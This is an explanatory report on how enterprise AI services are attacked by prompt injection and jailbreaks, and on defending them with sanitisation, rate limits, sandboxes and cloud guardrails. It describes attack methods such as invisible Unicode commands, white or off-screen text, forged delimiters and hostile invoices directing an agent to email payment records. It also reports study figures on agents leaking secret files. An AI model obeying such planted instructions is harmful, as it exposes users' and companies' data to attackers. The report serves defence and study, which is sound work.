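# Input sanitisation, rate limits and sandboxing against prompt injection and jailbreaks in enterprise AI services

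## How hostile text reaches an enterprise AI service

Prompt injection and jailbreaks use ordinary text to attack services that run on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. A prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application or its user. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. Companies now offer language models to customers and use them in their own accounting and support systems, with controls that filter input, check output, cap use and restrict what the model can access. How well these controls work depends on how the hostile text reaches the model.

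### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A chat application stores a conversation as separate messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model's replies. According to *Messages and Special Tokens*, part of a Hugging Face course, software joins all the messages into a single prompt before the model receives them.

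Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives a harmless example in which the system message is an instruction to talk like a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software writes a marker for the system role, the pirate instruction, a marker for the user role, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. Without that last marker, it may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers are a convention the model learns in training, and two chat models built on the same base model can use different ones.

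An enterprise application adds more text to the model's input. To answer a question, it may fetch documents, emails or web pages and insert them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the model is an agent, which works in a loop and acts through tools, the application also adds the result of every tool call (a structured request from the model that triggers an external action, such as sending an email or running code). One sequence can therefore contain text from a developer, an employee, several suppliers and a stranger's web page.

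The role markers do label all this, and an outsider who writes a web page has no control over the label that the application puts on it, but nothing forces the model to treat the text according to its label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the label affects the model. They put the same passages of plain web text under each role label in turn and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell which label a passage had carried. Because the words were always the same, the probe could learn only the trace that a label leaves in the activations. Then they gave the models real user messages under the tool-output label, the one under which an injected command reaches an agent. The wording of these messages outweighed the label. Across four open-weight models, the probe put the probability of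 "user" at 76 to 88% on average, and that of "tool output" never above 20%.

This also affects behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the attack worked 2% of the time in the group where the hostile command scored least user-like on the probe, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored most user-like. The probed models are mid-sized (20 to 120 billion parameters), so the exact figures may not hold for the largest commercial models.

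### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Software engineers have seen a similar problem before in SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's entry into a command, such as one that finds a customer by name. With the right punctuation, a visitor can end the name early and have the database run the rest of the entry as a command. A parameterised query prevents this. The program gives the database the command with an empty slot in it and passes the visitor's entry separately as the value for that slot. The database then treats the entry as a name to look up, whatever it contains.

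The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 with this precedent in mind. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, traced both to "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input".

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C called it dangerous to compare the two attacks. A database engine treats instructions and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token and makes no such distinction. Engineers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark the data for it, or try to detect attacks, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concluded that prompt injection may never be fixed as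 completely as SQL injection.

The post instead compares the model to a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who authorised each request. A language model has no reliable record of who made a given request, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The damage depends on what the model can do. Willison's example is an email assistant that receives a stranger's message asking it to forward any password-reset emails and delete the evidence. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to reconsider using a language model at all where the business cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

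The argument from token prediction is stronger for present models than for all possible ones. A model that predicts tokens might still learn to treat labelled text reliably as data, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether a different design or training method could cleanly separate instructions from data. Until one does, companies have to plan without the guarantee of separation that a database gives. Even a good fix isn't adopted automatically. David C recalls a decade of breaches before safer defaults made SQL injection rare on websites, and fears a repeat with generative AI. "Rare" may overstate the improvement, since MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses still ranked SQL injection second.

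### Who attacks and who is harmed

Two invented services illustrate how the attacks differ. An *invoice assistant* works in a company's accounts department. When a clerk asks it to process the day's invoices, it opens what suppliers have emailed, runs code to check the sums against purchase orders, and sends email to suppliers and colleagues. A *customer chatbot* sits on a retailer's public website, where anyone can type into it, and it can only answer.

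A visitor who tries to talk the chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon is attempting a jailbreak. The user is the attacker, and if the attempt works, the harm falls on other people and on the retailer whose name is on the answer.

Someone posing as a supplier might send an invoice containing instructions for the assistant to email the company's payment records to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never logs in but plants hostile text in content that the model reads for an innocent user. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its catalogue of attacks on AI, where a third party mounts the attack and the user is in many cases the one harmed. The text could also stall the assistant with pointless work or make it report a false total. NIST also describes a worm, an email that directs an assistant to send similar emails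 to everyone in the contact list. The attacker need not be a professional criminal. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it.

Direct prompt injection falls between these cases. The user types the attack, as in a jailbreak, but aims it at the application's own instructions. Willison gives the example of a translation service whose user enters a demand for a pirate poem instead of text to translate. A visitor who got the retailer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and reveal its confidential system message would be doing the same thing.

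Writers define these terms differently. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of NIST's catalogue wrongly filed jailbreaking under prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because a jailbreak needs only a user and a rule to break, with no application around the model and no untrusted document. The two can combine, since a hostile document may contain a jailbreak. Vendors' definitions can differ too. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a sales page for email protection, uses "direct" for an email that tries to make an AI agent act and "indirect" for one that tries to make a security scanner pass it as harmless. Both are indirect by NIST's definition, so a vendor's figures for "direct" attacks may not count what NIST calls direct attacks.

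Attackers already try something close to the invoice case. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both human readers and AI assistants. Later that month, Sublime Security observed a campaign that *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes in more detail. The campaign sent fake invoices for about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, with forged reply chains and a discount that was about to expire. The emails also carried an instruction that an AI agent could read but a person could not see. These reports are evidence that attackers are trying this, but they don't establish how often it works.

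### From arrival to action

A request passes several points at which a company can place a control.

| Point on the path | Invoice assistant | Customer chatbot | Control at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request arrives | A clerk asks for the day's invoices | A visitor types a question | Rate limit: a cap on requests or computing per user in a given time. Attempt limit: a rule that blocks a session or account after a set number of flagged requests |
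| The application prepares the text | It fetches suppliers' emails and attachments | It adds the retailer's help pages | Input sanitisation: removing, rewriting or marking parts of an input before the model reads it |
| The text is ready for the model | Request and invoices together | The question and the conversation so far | Screening classifier: a separate model that labels text as safe or hostile; vendors call it a guardrail |
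| The model produces output | A draft email, some code or a tool call | A reply | Output check, by a classifier or a fixed rule |
| The model requests an action | A tool call to send an email or run code | None | Limits on tool calls, on the principle of least privilege: only the access that the task requires |
| Code runs | Sums and comparisons | None | Sandbox: an execution environment whose access to files, network and credentials is restricted from outside the model. Egress control: a restriction on where the system can send data |
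| Throughout | Records of emails, code and tool calls | Records of conversations | Monitoring |

Adversarial testing, in which people deliberately attack the service to find its weaknesses, covers the whole path. Training the model to resist attacks happens earlier and is mostly up to the firm that makes the model.

The result of each tool call the invoice assistant makes goes back into the sequence. A classifier that screens only the clerk's request will therefore miss any hostile text in an attachment that the assistant opens halfway through a task.

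The attacker's position also affects which controls work. A rate limit on the clerk's account does not stop a fraudster who sends one hostile invoice, and an attempt limit on that account could lock out the clerk. On the chatbot, both limits apply to the attacker, but a sandbox does not help because the harm is in the reply itself.

Controls that screen text have to detect hostile wording, and an attack can be worded in endless ways. A sandbox with no access to the outside network doesn't depend on detection. Code inside it cannot send out the payment records, even if the model follows the invoice's instructions. The assistant's email tool could still send them, so it needs its own limit. For this reason, David C prioritises restricting what the system can do over trying to keep hostile text out.

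### Measuring a control

*Attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Suppose testers write 50 hostile invoices and run each one four times, and payment records leave the company in 14 of the 200 runs. The rate per attempt is 7%. If those 14 successes came from ten different invoices, the rate per test case is 20%. Both are attack success rates, so a reader comparing two products needs to know which one each vendor used. Jailbreak tests are also harder to score, because somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's reply was really the forbidden thing, while an email either left the company or did not.

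The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that a control wrongly flags or blocks. If a classifier stops 150 of 10,000 harmless invoices, the rate is 1.5%. Even at this low rate, most of the invoices it stops may be harmless. If it also caught nine of ten hostile invoices in the same period, a clerk would have to review 159 invoices to find those nine.

*Clean utility* is the share of ordinary tasks that a defended system completes when nobody is attacking it. If the invoice assistant finishes 90 of 100 routine tasks without controls and 81 with them, its clean utility is 81%, nine percentage points below its undefended rate. The false positive rate may not reveal this loss. For example, a rule against emailing new addresses flags no invoices but prevents the assistant from answering a new supplier. A security figure means little without clean utility, because an assistant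 that refuses everything scores zero on both attack success rate and clean utility.

All of these numbers depend on the test, and the attack success rate depends most on whether the attack can change. A *fixed attack* comes from a prepared list and stays the same whatever the defence does. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises after seeing how the defended system responds. A classifier that stops 490 of 500 listed attacks leaves a fixed-attack success rate of 2%, but a real attacker whose first try fails can write another. Willison considers stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in security for this reason. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in 100 tries and about 95% in 300. Real tries are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than this, and one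 who resends the same text may do worse.

A model that resists standard attacks can still fail against a new one, even if the attacker never revises it. Ye and colleagues gave agents access to a command line and a file of secrets, then asked them to summarise a web page that contained a hostile command. A standard injection extracted the file in 0 to 2% of cases on every model but one, where it reached 26%. Their own attack, which they submitted once and never adjusted, succeeded in 56 to 70% of cases across all the models. They also cite tests in which human attackers who were free to adapt succeeded in close to 100% of cases against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

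## Which controls enterprises deploy

There is little public data on which of these controls companies use. Surveys tend to cover whether an organisation has an AI policy or programme, which reveals little about how it protects its model from malicious input. The large cloud platforms' documentation helps fill the gap by showing which controls are on by default. Those controls probably protect far more customers than ones that are off by default, because they cover even customers who never think about them.

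### What the surveys found

The best government figures come from the UK's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted by the research firm Ipsos for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, Ipsos questioned the person most responsible for cyber security at each of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. Among the businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools, and 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. In that second group, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no such plans.

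The 24% figure is probably too low for businesses that already run AI, because the group includes some that are only considering it and have nothing to protect yet. It is also a weak guide to large companies, since 1,154 of the businesses were micro businesses and only 155 were large. Ipsos did not ask about individual AI controls, so "practices or processes" could mean anything from a sandbox to a written staff policy.

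Ipsos asked about security in general and found that 13% of businesses had carried out penetration testing, in which experts attack a company's systems to find weaknesses, in the previous 12 months. A business that has never tested its ordinary network is unlikely to have tested its chatbot, so the share of all businesses that do adversarial testing of AI is probably lower.

The available figure for input filtering comes from Darktrace, which sells AI-based security products. For its 2026 report, Darktrace asked security leaders (more than 1,500, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association) which controls their organisations had put in place against the risks of generative AI. Of these, 34% reported "prompt filtering or other input/output controls" and 42% reported "model monitoring or drift detection". The most common answers were identity or role-based controls on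 access to AI tools (60%) and data loss prevention, software that looks for confidential data leaving the company (54%).

These categories are too broad to show much about prompt injection. The 34% lumps together input sanitisation, screening classifiers and output checks. Drift detection usually watches for a decline in a model's accuracy, which would not reveal an attack. The 60% is weak evidence of least privilege, because the wording suggests controls on which employees may use an AI tool, and a company can have those while its invoice assistant has access to everything. Another 39% of respondents blocked public AI tools altogether, so many of them were probably thinking about staff who paste company data into a chatbot.

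Survey answers can also depend on the respondent's role. The Journal of Accountancy reported on a survey of 536 practitioners and 57 senior executives by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Half of the executives said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of the practitioners. The gap could partly be chance because the survey included only 57 executives, but it is a reason for caution about surveys that ask only leaders.

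Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives a bleaker picture of agents, reporting that most in production rely on either a defensive system message, which tells the model not to obey injected commands, or a homemade list of what is allowed. The claim is plausible, but it is a vendor's impression in a post announcing an alternative.

Adoption of rate limits, attempt limits, sandboxes for agents and adversarial testing of AI services is unknown. DSIT and the Home Office first asked about AI in this edition of their survey, and they could easily find out by adding a follow-up question about individual controls.

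### What the cloud platforms supply

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer screening classifiers to companies that run models on their clouds, but they differ in what they enable by default.

Microsoft Foundry has classifiers for hostile text called Prompt Shields. One shield looks for attacks in the user's own prompt, and the other looks for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the shield for direct attacks is on by default and the shield for indirect attacks is off. That page covers an older version of the Foundry portal, but Microsoft's list of defaults from June 2026 also includes user prompt injection and omits indirect attacks. These defaults give the retailer's chatbot some protection against its visitors, but for the invoice assistant they screen the innocent clerk's prompts and not the suppliers' emails.

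Microsoft's set-up guide says that, as well as switching on the second shield, the application has to put tags around each document so that the shield can find it. For an agent, the company must also choose which of four points to scan: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points are still in preview, which means Microsoft has not fully released them, and they work only for agents built with its own agent service. An agent uses its model's set of controls until somebody assigns it its own set, which replaces the model's completely. A company that customises an agent can therefore lose a check that it thought it had.

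Any customer may turn off Microsoft's Prompt Shields, but customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off its filters for violence or hate speech.

According to Microsoft's guide, each scan adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. If the invoice assistant made ten tool calls in a task and the company scanned all four points, there would be 22 scans (one of the request, one of the final answer and two for each tool call). Run one after another, they would add between 1.1 and 2.2 seconds. A clerk would hardly notice that in a task that takes a minute, but a customer waiting for a chatbot might notice even a smaller delay.

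Amazon Web Services (AWS) leaves more to the customer. Its Bedrock Guardrails product can filter harmful content, banned topics, chosen words, personal data and what AWS calls prompt attacks. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a developer creates a guardrail and then names it in the call to the model. A developer who does neither gets no screening from the product unless an administrator has imposed a guardrail.

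Even a configured filter can fail to run. A developer's system message and an attack often look alike, since both tell the model what it is and how to behave. To keep the filter from flagging the developer's instructions, AWS has developers put tags around the user's input. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that with InvokeModel, one of the standard ways of calling a model, the filter does not check for prompt attacks if the tags are missing. Developers can easily leave out the tags without noticing, because the service still answers ordinary questions as before.

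AWS defines prompt injection as something in a user's prompt, which NIST calls direct injection. For applications that retrieve documents, AWS notes that a company may want to check only the user's input and not the search results. That should reduce false alarms, but the check would miss indirect prompt injection in the search results.

AWS acknowledges on its security blog that its guardrails cover the model's input and output but not an agent's interactions with its tools. It has since begun to cover these interactions. Companies can now have guardrails check the input of every call an agent makes through AWS's gateway, and the output of every authorised action (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). For the invoice assistant, these checks are more useful than checks on the model's input and output.

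Google's Model Armor is a separate screening service that also works with models on other clouds. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes only the filter for child sexual abuse material as always on. Customers have to turn on detection of prompt injection and jailbreaks, set the confidence level at which Model Armor flags content, and choose between logging and blocking. Google recommends starting with logging alone, to learn how much legitimate traffic the filter would stop. This is sensible, but a company that never moves on to blocking has only a record of the attacks. Even in blocking mode, Model Armor returns a verdict that the calling application has to act on.

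Google recommends starting with a medium threshold for injection and jailbreak detection in Model Armor, its screening service. For applications like Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant, it recommends the least sensitive setting to avoid false positives. An assistant that reads a company's documents may therefore start with weaker detection than a simpler service. Model Armor scans the text of PDFs and Office files but not the images inside them, so a company that receives scanned invoices needs another check for those. Model Armor also checks each prompt without considering earlier messages in the conversation.

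| Platform | Attack typed by a user | Hostile text in documents or tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | On by default | Off by default. The application must tag documents, and scans of agents' tools are in preview |
| Amazon Bedrock | Off until the customer sets up a guardrail. Some calls also need tags | The customer can add guardrails to an agent's calls through AWS's gateway |
| Google Model Armor | Off until the customer enables it | Off until the customer enables it. Covers text in PDFs and Office files |

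AWS, Microsoft and Google all let a central security team enforce controls that developers might forget to add. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a policy that applies one guardrail to every Bedrock model call in an organisation, and individual departments can add their own. Microsoft has policies that mandate minimum controls, and Google has "floor settings" that do the same for Model Armor. For a large company that uses them, these central controls may matter more than the defaults, but no published figure shows how many companies do.

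### What official advice puts first

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, produces the best-known list in this field, which ranks risks rather than controls. Prompt injection is first among its risks to applications built on language models. The list also includes "excessive agency", which TechInformed summarises as a system being able to do damage because it has too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy. The remedy is to reduce these, which a company might miss if it looks only at the top entry and buys a prompt filter.

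The UK's NCSC is more explicit about controls. David C sorts its advice on prompt injection under four headings, which amount to awareness, secure design, making attacks harder, and monitoring. Awareness means that developers know about the attack and whoever owns the risk accepts that no product will remove it. Under secure design, he gives more weight to deterministic safeguards on what the system can do than to filtering. Deterministic safeguards are fixed rules outside the model that give the same result however an attacker words the text.

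He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it reads. The rule is simple but demanding. The invoice assistant checks suppliers' sums against the company's purchase orders, which suppliers have no right to browse. Under a strict reading, a model that has just read an invoice could not open those orders, so the company would have to split the job into parts with different access.

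David C puts filters and markings under "make it harder". He thinks marking untrusted text as data can help, but he is wary of blocking known bad phrases. He warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Under monitoring, he suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all model inputs and outputs. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one.

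David C aligned these steps with TS 104 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. The NCSC's advice and the ETSI standard therefore shouldn't count as independent support for the same priorities.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, divides the work among several parties. Model developers should defend their models against prompt injection and help those further down the chain with safeguards. Deployers, the companies that put agents into service, should use sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring, input and output checks and, where appropriate, audit logs. Users decide which permissions to grant, and the possible damage grows with what they grant. The Forum's members have an interest in giving deployers so much to do, but it is hard to see who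 else could do some of it, since a model's developer does not know which addresses a particular accounts department needs to email.

The Forum agrees with David C that a company should not rely on detection alone and should set fixed limits on tools and actions that no text in the model's context can override. It is more favourable to classifiers than David C, however. It says fixed rules alone may reduce usefulness too much, so developers may add classifiers to lower attackers' success rate. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, but concedes that users may approve requests without reading them.

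NIST contributes to this advice mostly indirectly. The Forum names several of NIST's general security standards, including the Cybersecurity Framework and the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, as still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent. These standards should help with access and logging, but they help less with a model that follows instructions contained in an invoice. The Forum says that existing frameworks did not anticipate the security problems of agents.

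David C and the Forum thus both treat restrictions on what a system can do as essential and detection as a supplement, while the cloud platforms' guardrail products consist mainly of detection. This is because a cloud provider can train one classifier and offer it to every customer, but useful restrictions depend on the task, and only the company knows what its assistant needs. The controls that official advice ranks first are therefore the least likely to come by default.

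Neither David C's four headings nor the Forum's list of deployers' duties includes rate limits. This matters little for indirect injection, but it makes the advice less useful to companies that run a public chatbot. Adversarial testing is better established in the guidance, as Microsoft and Google both tell customers to test their settings before relying on them. But the Forum lists standard methods for testing agents as an open problem, so two companies that report testing their agents may have run very different tests.

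## Cleaning and marking untrusted input

Some methods of input sanitisation delete characters or hidden passages, some rewrite the text, and others keep it whole but mark it as untrusted.

Five versions of the hostile invoice show how these methods differ. In the first four, the fraudster commands the invoice assistant to email the company's payment records to an outside address. The first version writes the command in characters that screens don't display, and the second prints it in white on a white page. The third and fourth use visible text. The third includes the stock phrase that tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions, while the fourth uses fresh wording. The fifth contains no command and only states, among the billing details, that the supplier's auditor receives payment records at a certain address.

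| Step | What it does | Hostile invoices it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Strict schema | Accepts only values of a fixed form | All five, if the assistant needs no free text |
| Unicode cleaning | Removes invisible characters and standardises the rest | Invisible characters |
| Stripping hidden text | Keeps only what a person would see | White text |
| Deny-list | Blocks known phrases | Stock phrase |
| Paraphrasing, retokenisation | Changes the wording, or how words break into tokens | None reliably |
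| Marking | Shows the model which text is untrusted | None for certain, but the model obeys less often |
| Second model | Deletes suspected instructions | Most commands, however worded |

### Narrow inputs and length caps

An input schema specifies what each field may contain. For an invoice, it might allow an eight-digit invoice number, a date, one of three currencies and an amount below a million with two decimal places. Ordinary code checks each value and rejects any that does not fit.

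Schemas are the most reliable form of sanitisation because the code doesn't have to detect hostile text. An amount field can accept 100 million values, none of which is an instruction. An attacker can still enter a false value, such as a fraudster's account number in place of the supplier's, so the company also has to compare the account number with the one on file.

A free-text field, such as one for comments, removes most of this protection. A length cap helps a little, since it limits the processing needed for a huge document and leaves less room for elaborate attacks, but a command to forward payment records fits into a dozen words. The retailer's chatbot has the same problem, because it can require an eight-digit order number but has to let visitors ask questions in their own words.

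Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a way to use schemas even when the source is free text. An agent with no privileges reads a source such as a supplier's email and fills in a form that has no free-text fields. A privileged agent sees only the form. According to Red Hat, this drastically reduces successful injections in benchmarks, but developers have to build it separately for each application, and the privileged agent sometimes fails at its task because the form leaves out context. For example, if the supplier writes that half the order will arrive in March and the form has no field for partial deliveries, the privileged agent doesn't receive that information.

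### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes invisible characters. An attacker can use them to encode a command that a model may decode but a person cannot see. An attacker can also hide a word from a keyword search by inserting invisible characters into it or replacing a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one.

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic obey invisible text. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced. Each model received trivia questions with an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Without tools or hints, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code but no hint, they gave it 0 to 11% of the time. When the system message also explained the encoding,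 the most susceptible models gave it 98 to 100% of the time. The invoice assistant can run code, but a fraudster who only sends invoices cannot write its system message, so the 0 to 11% range is the better guide. Cleaning takes so little effort that there is little reason to accept even this low rate.

Unicode normalisation converts different ways of writing a character into one standard form. NFC merges only exact equivalents, while NFKC also replaces variants, such as the extra-wide Latin letters of East Asian typesetting, with plain letters. Neither turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones, so that conversion needs a separate table of look-alikes. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, combined NFKC with a table of 47 look-alike pairs and the removal of invisible characters. After an attack that inserted invisible characters, this combination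 restored 97% of documents exactly. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the originals.

Those changes can corrupt accounting records. NFKC turns m² into m2, and 5½ hours on a bill into 51⁄2 hours. A look-alike table can garble the name of a Bulgarian supplier. Deleting every invisible character also damages text in some languages. *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning scanned books, keeps two invisible joining characters because they carry meaning in scripts such as Persian. Removing the "tag" characters, an invisible set that attackers can use to spell out English text, does less damage. According to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, it mainly turns a few flag emoji, such as those of Scotland and Wales, into plain black flags.

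Cleaning code can contain mistakes. AWS found that a commonly recommended Java function, which goes through the text only once, can leave fragments that combine into a new invisible character. AWS's own version repeats the cleaning until nothing changes. The order of the steps also matters. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, first replaces control characters with a visible symbol, then removes characters that reverse the reading direction, and then removes invisible ones. Next it labels any line that begins with a role name such as "system:", so that a supplier's text cannot be mistaken for the developer's. Finally, it inserts an invisible character to break up marks that could end a quoted block early. The removal step would delete this character if it ran last.

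*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and the normalised text, raising an alert where they differ, and logging whatever the cleaning removed. These records are useful even when the cleaned copy is harmless. An English invoice would not normally contain several hundred invisible characters, so the company should find out who sent one that does.

### Hidden text and active content

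Suppliers' emails usually arrive as HTML, the language of web pages, which offers many ways to hide text. A sender can set the font size to zero, move a passage off the screen, match its colour to the background or put it in an image's description. An HTML sanitiser removes these passages, along with active content such as scripts.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how much cleaning helps. They planted commands in 6,200 pages styled as social media posts and had open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters answer questions from them. Sanitising the HTML cut attack success from 34.0% to 12.3% for hidden passages, from 30.1% to 9.8% for off-screen text, and from 27.8% to 11.1% for image descriptions. It made almost no difference to the success rate of commands in invisible characters (23.2% before, 23.0% after), but Unicode normalisation reduced that rate to 7.8%.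 Neither method did much against commands in screen-reader labels, which succeeded only 9.6% of the time without any cleaning.

The average attack success rate fell from 24.9% to 4.7% when both kinds of cleaning were combined with a rule that the model must cite a passage for every sentence it writes. The citation rule accounts for part of the drop. The drawbacks of cleaning were small. HTML sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a typical query of about one second, and normalisation added 5. Together they reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

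Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49% were commands in the visible body text, which a sanitiser is supposed to keep. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, classified the injections it had found on live web pages. Plain visible text, often in a page's footer, was the most common method, at 37.8%. Another 19.8% were in HTML attributes, and 16.9% used a style rule that stops the browser from displaying them. These shares cover only the injections Unit 42 detected, so they may undercount the best-hidden attacks.

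Some attackers also try to defeat the sanitiser. Unit 42 found one page with 24 injection attempts, including a script that decoded its text only after a delay, when a scanner might already have finished. An assistant that reads emails without running their scripts does not receive that text, but an agent with a web browser may. Other attackers split a command across several page elements so that no single piece looks suspicious. A company should therefore assemble the text as the model will receive it before checking it.

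For a PDF invoice, the company can convert each page to an image and run text recognition on the image. This removes white text on a white page, because the software reads only what is visible. However, text recognition occasionally misreads figures, and very small or faint print may still get through.

### Lists of forbidden phrases

A deny-list blocks or deletes text that contains known attack phrases. It would stop the invoice with the stock phrase but miss the one with fresh wording. David C is wary of the method because a language model can interpret an unlimited number of rephrasings. A command with five key words, each with ten usable synonyms, has 100,000 possible wordings, before any change of word order or language.

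SQL injection is easier to filter because a database accepts only a strict grammar. A language model can follow instructions written with odd punctuation, fragmented phrasing or a mixture of languages, and Unit 42 found attackers using all of these. Cleaning up the Unicode before searching the input for attacks helps with altered characters, but not with translated instructions.

Deny-lists do catch careless attackers. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases found on live web pages by matching familiar phrases, so some attackers still use these phrases. The cases can't show what share of attackers do, because a search for known phrases finds only attacks that contain them.

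Deny-lists also block harmless text. A security consultant's invoice for a training course might quote the stock phrase, as Unit 42's article does. Deny-lists are therefore more useful for flagging documents to log or have someone review than as the company's main defence.

### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

In paraphrasing, a model rewords the untrusted text before the main model reads it. Retokenisation keeps the words but splits them into different tokens, so "payment" might become "pay" and "ment". Both can disrupt attacks that depend on an exact sequence of characters, such as the seemingly nonsensical jailbreak strings that automated searches can find.

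The hostile invoices do not depend on an exact sequence. A faithful paraphrase of "send the records to this address" still contains the request, and a model can usually read a word that has been split into pieces. If the paraphrase omits the command, the rewriting model has in effect acted as a filter, and developers can train or prompt a model to do that directly. Paraphrasing also suits accounting poorly, because it may change an invoice's total. It suits a chatbot better, because small changes to a visitor's wording seldom matter.

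### Marking text as untrusted

Role labels do little to make a model treat text as data, as Ye and colleagues' experiments showed. *Spotlighting* marks the text itself more heavily. Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested three kinds at Microsoft in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol throughout it, for instance in place of every space. Encoding converts the whole document into a code that capable models can read, such as base64, which writes any data with 64 plain characters. In each case the system message explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

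Hines and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the older text-davinci-003 on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a command to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack worked 50 to 60% of the time. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about a document, the attack still worked 8.0% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

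Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding badly reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance because the model made decoding mistakes, but it did little harm to GPT-4's. Encoding also lengthens the text, by a third for base64.

These results are dated, since the models are from 2022 and 2023. The scoring was also lenient for judging an agent. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer entirely, so a model that wrote the summary and also followed the command counted as safe. By that standard, an invoice assistant that processed the invoice and then emailed out the payment records would count as safe, even though the fraudster's attack had worked. Hines and colleagues report the same trends under a looser measure, but getting a model to output a single keyword is still a much simpler goal than getting it to make a tool call.

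They advised against delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbol can imitate the end of the document. A marker that changes with every request is harder to imitate. If it consists of *k* characters drawn at random from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1/*N*ᵏ, or one in 24.3 million for five characters from a set of 30. An encoding must also prevent an attacker from choosing text that turns into a readable command once encoded.

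Random markers prevent forgery, but the model may still obey marked text. Hines and colleagues compare this to old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the callers' voices. Giving the tones their own frequencies prevented accidental signals, but people could still imitate the tones to get free calls. Phone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which current language models lack.

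*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that spotlighting works partly by changing how text is split into tokens. Google inserted markers into emails every eight characters and found that they helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's trigger words. The model may therefore not have learned much about which text to trust.

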